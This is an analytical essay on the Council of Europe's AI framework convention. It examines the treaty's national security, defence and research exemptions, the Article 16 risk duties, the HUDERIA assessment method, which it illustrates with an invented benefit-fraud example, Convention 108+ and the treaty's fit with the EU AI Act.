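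When it ratified in May 2026, the EU declared that it would use the AI Act to apply the treaty's duties to companies that market, supply or use AI systems in the EU. EU governments had already decided, in the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision on the conclusion, on behalf of the European Union* (2025), to implement the treaty exclusively through the AI Act and other EU law. The EU has therefore taken the stronger option without adding any new duty for companies. The declaration's wording also seems to leave out a European firm that develops a system solely for customers abroad, although the treaty covers the whole life of a system, from design to retirement.

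### National security

The treaty does not define national security interests, so in practice each government decides what counts. The exemption depends on an activity's purpose, not on who carries it out, so it also covers a company that analyses intercepted calls for an intelligence agency.

If an intelligence agency uses AI to search phone and internet traffic for suspected foreign agents, the treaty does not require the state to assess the system's risks, provide a way to complain about it or report on it to the other Parties. The state must still respect international human rights law. In Norway or the United Kingdom, someone who suspects that the agency has spied on them unlawfully can take a case as far as the European Court of Human Rights. If the tax authority uses the same system to find undeclared income, the treaty applies to that use. The explanatory report confirms this for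 "dual use" systems, which serve both security and other purposes.

The passages on dual use and ordinary policing that limit the exemption appear only in the explanatory report. A government that wanted to read the exemption more widely could point out that the report is not binding.

Critics mainly object that the exemption is too easy to invoke. SecurityWeek quoted Francesca Fanucci of the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), who called the treaty's principles and obligations "overbroad and fraught with caveats" and questioned whether anyone could enforce them effectively. The magazine gave the security clause as a prime example because governments can connect almost anything to national security when international tensions are high. In *Potential loopholes in new European legislation*, ECNL and the campaign group Stop Killer Robots warned that governments could use intrusive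 AI whenever they cited national security.

Part of Fanucci's complaint applies to any framework convention. The 2020 feasibility study argued for broad principles because detailed rules might be premature, deter states from joining and obstruct innovation. That is a reasonable defence of general wording in the principles, but a weak argument for a vague exemption, because governments have the most to gain from vagueness in exemptions.

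The Assembly proposed a narrower clause, drafted by Ævarsdóttir, that would have let a Party restrict the treaty's provisions only if an activity was "necessary" to protect national security or defence. The adopted text requires only that the activity be "related to" national security. Under the Assembly's version, the treaty would have covered the surveillance system in the example unless the government could justify it as necessary, even if the agency found it useful. The ministers adopted the treaty a month later without this change.

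Babická and Giacomin argue that a blanket exemption does not fit the approach of the Strasbourg court, which normally weighs security against the right at stake in each case. They concede that the court has been inconsistent and has sometimes given governments more latitude. The usual reply is that the exemption does not affect the court's work, because the European Convention on Human Rights still applies to intelligence agencies.

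The Conference of INGOs, which represents NGOs at the Council of Europe, had anticipated this reply during the negotiations. Its *Limitations Related To National Security In CoE Framework Convention on AI* points out that the European Convention does not bind the non-European states the treaty was designed to attract. For those states, the final text relies on other international law, mainly the UN's International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which also restricts what governments may do in the name of security. But no international court enforces the Covenant, and the United States, Japan and Israel have not accepted the procedure that lets individuals complain to its supervisory committee.

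The argument that existing law is enough is also hard to reconcile with Penninckx's own account of the treaty. He told the companies that it was meant to fill "any legal gaps" that rapid technological change had opened in human rights law and the protection of democracy. If existing law can deal with intelligence agencies' use of AI, it is unclear why police use needs a new treaty. Otherwise, the exemption leaves a gap where secrecy already makes abuse difficult to discover.

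The Conference of the Parties could in theory press governments to read the national security exemption narrowly, but the EU has made this less likely. In its 2025 decision, the Council of the European Union treated national security as wholly excluded from the treaty, although Article 3 only frees a Party from having to apply the treaty in that area. The Council also instructed the Commission, which represents the EU at the Conference, not to discuss or take any position on the subject. Because the EU joins on behalf of its 27 members, no one at the Conference will be accountable for their intelligence agencies.

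### National defence

The treaty exempts national defence in a single sentence, without conditions. The drafters took the wording from the Council of Europe's 1949 founding statute, which puts national defence outside the organisation's remit. Penninckx also gave this as the reason for the exemption, and he was right not to include defence among the "limited" exemptions, because the treaty exempts it entirely.

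The statute is a weaker reason for the defence clause than Penninckx implied. Babická and Giacomin read the statute as keeping the Council of Europe out of matters such as military spending, weapons and alliances, but not as suspending its human rights work whenever soldiers are involved. The Council's European Convention on Human Rights has an article on what states may do in wartime, and the Strasbourg court has applied the Convention to the conduct of British troops in Iraq. The negotiators could have excluded weapons and military operations while covering, for example, the software an army uses to select recruits. The Assembly wanted to delete the clause and deal with defence under its stricter test of necessity.

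Article 3 exempts national defence from the treaty. The explanatory report correctly notes that international law still governs military AI, and a general human rights treaty was never likely to regulate autonomous weapons. However, Article 3 requires security activities to respect human rights law and democratic institutions, but sets no such condition for defence. This gives a government whose intelligence service is part of its defence ministry a reason to classify the service's surveillance as a defence matter.

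### Research and development

The research exemption is the narrowest of the three. It covers only systems not yet made available for use, and it does not apply if testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A laboratory that trains face recognition software on images of paid volunteers is probably exempt, but the treaty applies if the laboratory tests the software on commuters at a railway station.

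Babická and Giacomin object that the exemption prevents any early check, so developers may build systems that violate human rights by design. They also complain that the treaty does not explain how to recognise harmful testing. Early drafts had expressly covered design and development. Under the explanatory report, a system that becomes available should in principle comply with the treaty in its design and development as well, which partly answers the objection. Two other provisions still apply during research. One calls on states to enable supervised environments for testing AI, and the other has them share information, as appropriate, about risks that emerge in research.

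A check after release comes late, however, because changing a finished system costs more than designing it properly. The phrase "made available for use" is also unclear when a company builds a powerful system and lets only its own staff use it. A system that screens the company's employees is plainly in use. If engineers use the system only to develop its successor, the company could argue that all of this use is still research.

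## Risk assessment, data protection law and the EU AI Act

Five of Penninckx's May 2024 slides cover what the treaty requires when an AI system falls within its scope. He began with seven principles: human dignity and individual autonomy, equality and non-discrimination, privacy and data protection, transparency and oversight, accountability and responsibility, safe innovation, and reliability. He wrote that AI activities must comply with all of them.

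Chapter III of the treaty addresses each principle to governments, in wording that varies in strength. A Party must have measures to ensure accountability for harm that AI systems cause. It has to take measures on reliability only "as appropriate", and on safe innovation the treaty only calls on it to allow supervised testing. Stoyanova argues that the principles could still guide the development of human rights standards more widely.

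The duties on remedies and notice are more concrete. According to the explanatory report, people harmed by an AI system often do not know it, or lack the information they need to complain. The treaty creates no new human rights, as Juncher (2024) told a policy summit in *The Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*. Its duties to keep and disclose records are therefore the clearest example of it filling "legal gaps", as Penninckx said it would.

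| Duty | Penninckx's slides | Treaty text |
|---|---|---|
| Records | Document the system and its use, and make this available to affected people | Applies only to systems that could significantly affect human rights; affected people receive the information "where appropriate and applicable" |
| Contesting a decision | Give people enough information to contest it | Applies if the system at least "substantially informed" the decision; each Party defines the phrase |
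| Complaints | Provide an effective way to complain to the authorities | The same |
| Notice | Tell people that they are interacting with an AI system | "Seek to ensure" this, "as appropriate for the context" |

The slides are a fair summary for a short talk, but they omit qualifications, and each omission makes the duties sound firmer than they are. On the duty to give notice, for example, the Council of Europe explains in the explanatory report that a chatbot on a government website would probably need a label, but a police system that works only if suspects are unaware of it would not.

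Penninckx also told the companies that the treaty "does not regulate technology and is essentially technology neutral", so that it would remain future-proof. The Council of Europe has almost the same sentence on its website, so this was the organisation's standard description. The treaty's duties therefore depend on what a system could do to people, whether it is a chatbot, a scoring model or a camera. A drawback of this approach is that the treaty has no specific rules for general-purpose models, which the EU AI Act does regulate.

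Penninckx said the negotiators borrowed the OECD's definition of AI, revised in November 2023, to keep definitions from proliferating. The EU AI Act uses a very similar one, so a company can usually decide once, for both texts, whether its software counts as AI.

### What Article 16 requires

Penninckx called risk management a "critical and crucial element" of governing AI. He described an "obligation for relevant AI actors" to assess a system's impacts repeatedly and to act on the results. Article 16 of the treaty places the duty on each Party rather than directly on companies, though his wording could suggest otherwise. Each Party must have measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate risks. These measures must reflect the severity and probability of harm, apply throughout the system's life, and include monitoring and documentation.

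According to the explanatory report, each government can sort types of AI system into risk classes itself or make operators assess their own systems, perhaps only in certain categories. Penninckx presented assessment by operators as if it were the only option. A government that does the sorting itself could rate all fraud-detection software as medium risk, never require anyone to examine a particular agency's system, and argue that it had complied with the convention.

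Penninckx's slide on bans understates Article 16. He wrote of a "possibility" for authorities to introduce bans or moratoria, which he called "red lines". States could always do that, but Article 16 adds a duty to assess whether a ban, a moratorium or some other measure is necessary for uses that a Party considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

The term "red lines" overstates what Article 16 requires. It usually means prohibitions that apply to everyone from the start, whereas Article 16 lets each Party decide which uses are incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, and choose a milder measure than a ban. The explanatory report also recommends reviewing bans so that governments can lift them if the risk falls.

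### HUDERIA, step by step

The treaty does not prescribe a method for assessing risk, but the Council of Europe offers one, HUDERIA, which public authorities and companies can use in whole or in part. The Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, originally proposed it. CAI adopted the general methodology on 28 November 2024, six months after Penninckx's talk, and the Committee of Ministers approved it in February 2025. A year later the ministers approved the first detailed tools, lists of risk factors, areas of concern and examples. The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) contains both the methodology and these tools. CDNET was due to produce further tools during 2026 on consulting affected people and dividing responsibilities.

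Suppose a national agency pays housing benefit to 500,000 households. It wants software to pick 10,000 of them a year for fraud investigations, and it will suspend their payments until each investigation ends. (The example and its figures are invented.)

The agency would start with the context-based risk analysis, or COBRA. Its team writes down the system's purpose, its data, the people it affects and what staff will do with the scores. It then looks for risk factors in the setting, the design and the deployment. Housing benefit is a high-stakes setting with many vulnerable people. If the developers trained the software on past investigations, its scores may reflect where investigators used to look rather than where fraud occurs. Once the system is running, busy investigators may treat a high score as proof. The team lists the rights at stake, such as privacy, equality and social security,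 and makes a first estimate of how severe and likely each harm is.

COBRA ends with a triage, in which a low-risk system needs no further steps and the team can drop a system whose risks outweigh its benefits. The team also considers "zero questions", including whether an existing method would solve the problem with less risk. Checking declared incomes against tax records might catch most of the fraud, in which case the agency should not go ahead with the system. Such risks are realistic. In 2020 a court in The Hague struck down the legislation behind SyRI, a Dutch system that combined government data to flag possible benefit fraud, because it violated the right to private life.

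If the agency goes ahead, it can consult the people affected. Under HUDERIA, the team first reflects on its own blind spots. This could be useful here, because salaried analysts may think of a four-week suspension as an inconvenience until tenants or debt advisers tell them that it leads to eviction notices.

Next comes the risk and impact assessment, in which the team rates each harm on four variables:

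- scale, meaning how serious the harm is;
- scope, meaning how many people it affects and for how long;
- reversibility, meaning how far the agency can restore people to their earlier situation;
- probability.

Say a trial run shows that 7,000 of the 10,000 flagged households did nothing wrong. Single parents head 50,000 of the 500,000 households and 2,100 of the 7,000 wrongly flagged ones, so the software has wrongly flagged 4.2 per cent of single-parent households and about 1.1 per cent of the rest. In HUDERIA's terms, single parents have a higher "level of exposure". Combined with what the tenants said about evictions, this makes wrongful suspension a severe harm that is likely and hard to reverse.

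The team then draws up a mitigation plan, which ranks the options from best to worst as avoid, mitigate, restore and compensate. The agency could avoid most of the harm by continuing payments until an investigator finds evidence of fraud. It could mitigate the bias by retraining the software on randomly chosen cases. It could restore payments to households that it wrongly cut off, and compensate those that lost their homes. In the plan, the team assigns responsibility for each measure. The team reviews the assessment periodically and whenever the software, the benefit rules or the population changes.

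The procedure is sensible, and it would probably have exposed the problem with single parents. But HUDERIA has no rule that a fourfold difference is too much. The team chooses how to combine the four ratings and whether to consult anyone, and no outsider has to check its work. An agency determined to use the software could complete every step and still use it.

There is little evidence yet on how many organisations use HUDERIA. In December 2025 GPPi listed its uptake among developments to watch and suggested pilot projects. In a session recorded in EuroDIG Wiki's *The Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2025), Jordi Ascensi Sala, Andorra's delegate to CAI, described plans for training and a shared library of completed assessments. He expected that a small municipality could learn from a similar one in another country. Such a library would also show whether assessments lead anyone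 to change or abandon a system.

### Objections to a voluntary method and a treaty without red lines

Penninckx acknowledged that HUDERIA is "stand-alone and non-binding" and said it supports the treaty with detailed guidance. The Council of Europe is more guarded in the published version, which describes HUDERIA as "not a means for implementing the Framework Convention" and states that it is not intended to set minimum standards.

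Ascensi Sala answered the objection that HUDERIA is voluntary by saying that the treaty obliges Parties to have some methodology and lets them choose which one. This is reasonable, since governments and companies already use other frameworks, such as the one from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. A compulsory European method might have put off the countries the treaty was meant to attract. The weakness is in Article 16 itself, which requires consultation and testing only "where appropriate", even though these are the two parts of an assessment most likely to produce unwelcome findings.

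The lack of red lines is the more serious objection. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) monitors how EU institutions handle personal data and was part of the EU delegation in CAI. On 11 March 2024, as the last negotiating session opened, the EDPS (2024) warned that the draft "could prove to be a missed opportunity". He was "deeply concerned" that it prohibited no uses of AI and gave no criteria or examples to help states decide what to prohibit. He also expected countries to apply the draft's general and declaratory provisions differently. Three days later the committee agreed a final text that still had no list of prohibited uses, so his objection also applies to the adopted treaty.

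Jasper Finke, who led the German delegation, gave the fullest reply at the 2025 session, speaking in a personal capacity. He said that the negotiators had about a year and a half and that more specific rules take more time. He saw the principles as a starting point that national laws and further work in Strasbourg would make more specific. GPPi reports that the negotiators also feared detailed rules would become outdated quickly.

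Time pressure explains why the treaty has no long list of bans, but not why it has none. The states agreed in the preamble to oppose the use of AI for repression, including arbitrary surveillance and censorship, but they did not prohibit these uses.

The EDPS pointed to the Council of Europe's ban on human cloning as a model, but this precedent supports both sides. The organisation opened its biomedicine convention for signature in 1997 and added the cloning ban in a separate protocol in 1998. It could ban social scoring by governments, for example, in the same way, although the protocol would bind only the states that ratified it.

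### What Convention 108+ adds

The AI treaty requires Parties to protect personal data but leaves the details to other laws. The explanatory report names Convention 108+ as one of these laws, and Penninckx listed it directly after the European Convention on Human Rights in his 2024 slides. In his 2023 keynote, he put data protection first, followed by cybercrime and then AI.

On the 2024 slide, Penninckx dated Convention 108+ to 1981, which is the date of the original convention. Convention 108+ is the same treaty as amended by a 2018 protocol. The 1981 text remains binding until the protocol takes effect, which requires 38 ratifications. In 2025 it was still a few short.

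Article 9 of the modernised text protects people from significant decisions based solely on automated processing unless someone takes their views into account. It also lets them ask for the reasoning behind data processing whose results affect them. If the housing agency's software suspended payments by itself, a household could invoke both rights. If an investigator genuinely reviewed each suspension, the rule on automated decisions would not apply, but the agency would normally still have to explain the reasoning on request. Article 10 adds a duty to examine the likely impact on people's rights before processing begins, which gave HUDERIA a precedent.

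Convention 108+ is stricter than the AI treaty in some ways. It covers companies without letting governments choose "other measures" for them. It also covers national security and defence, where any exception must have a basis in law and be necessary and proportionate. Its coverage of defence weakens Penninckx's argument that the Council of Europe's statute required the AI treaty to leave out defence.

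Its main limit is that it protects only personal data. If a police force uses AI to assign patrols to streets on the basis of anonymous crime counts, the convention does not apply to the software's choices, even if residents of some streets face far more stops. Someone who floods a town with AI-written false news before an election may not need personal data either. The AI treaty's duties on equality and on protecting public debate address such cases.

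People also learn little about wider patterns by exercising their individual data rights. A single mother who obtains the reasoning behind her own score cannot tell that the software wrongly flags single parents four times as often as other people. Someone has to test the whole system to find that out, which is the best argument for having Article 16 as well as data protection law.

### How the treaty fits with the EU AI Act

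Penninckx called the treaty and the EU AI Act "complementary instruments". He said the Act replaces national legislation with directly applicable EU law, while the treaty deals with "intergovernmental cooperation" on regulating AI. This understates the treaty's scope, since it also imposes domestic duties on each Party. His colleague Juncher called the two "fully compatible", and Finke said they work on different levels, with the Act in effect implementing the treaty.

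The European Commission (2025) describes the AI Act as fully harmonising the rules for putting AI systems on the EU market and using them there, to promote trustworthy AI and protect health, safety and fundamental rights. The Act would probably class the housing agency's software as high-risk, because its list of such systems includes those that authorities use to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim benefits. The developer would then have to test and document the software and design it for human oversight before selling it. The agency would have to assess the software's effects on fundamental rights before using it. Under the treaty, only the state has obligations, and it answers to the other Parties for meeting them.

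Unlike the treaty, the Act also bans some AI practices outright. Since February 2025 it has prohibited practices such as social scoring and the untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases. Most of the rules for high-risk systems were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the rules for uses such as welfare by up to sixteen months.

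The treaty adds little that an EU resident would notice. The Council of the European Union found that the treaty's scope and provisions "coincide to a large extent" with the AI Act, through which the EU has chosen to implement the treaty. The main benefit is a minimum standard that the EU cannot change alone. If the EU later weakened the Act so far that people could no longer complain about AI decisions, it would break the treaty. However, the standard is low, and any Party can leave the treaty at a few months' notice.

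Under Article 27, Parties that are EU members apply EU rules in their relations with each other. If France and Germany disagreed about an AI system used in both countries, EU law would govern the dispute. For now this provision has little effect on the 27 member governments because none of them has joined the treaty separately.

That could change because of a dispute over votes. The Council of the European Union wants the EU to have 27 votes in the Conference of the Parties. If the EU does not get them, the Commission should propose letting the member states join alongside it. If the treaty entered into force with the EU and four other Parties, the EU would have 27 of the 31 votes. The other four could block this arrangement because the Conference adopts its rules of procedure by consensus. If they accepted it, the Conference would be a weak check on the EU.

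"Complementary" is more accurate outside the EU. A foreign company that sells AI systems in the EU must follow the Act, but the Act generally does not apply to a British or Swiss benefits agency that scores its own residents. If those countries ratified, the treaty would require them to ensure that such an agency documents its system, that people can complain about it and that an independent body oversees compliance. But the treaty lets Parties "adopt or maintain" measures, so Britain could ratify, change nothing and tell the other Parties in its first report that its equality and data protection laws already meet the requirements.
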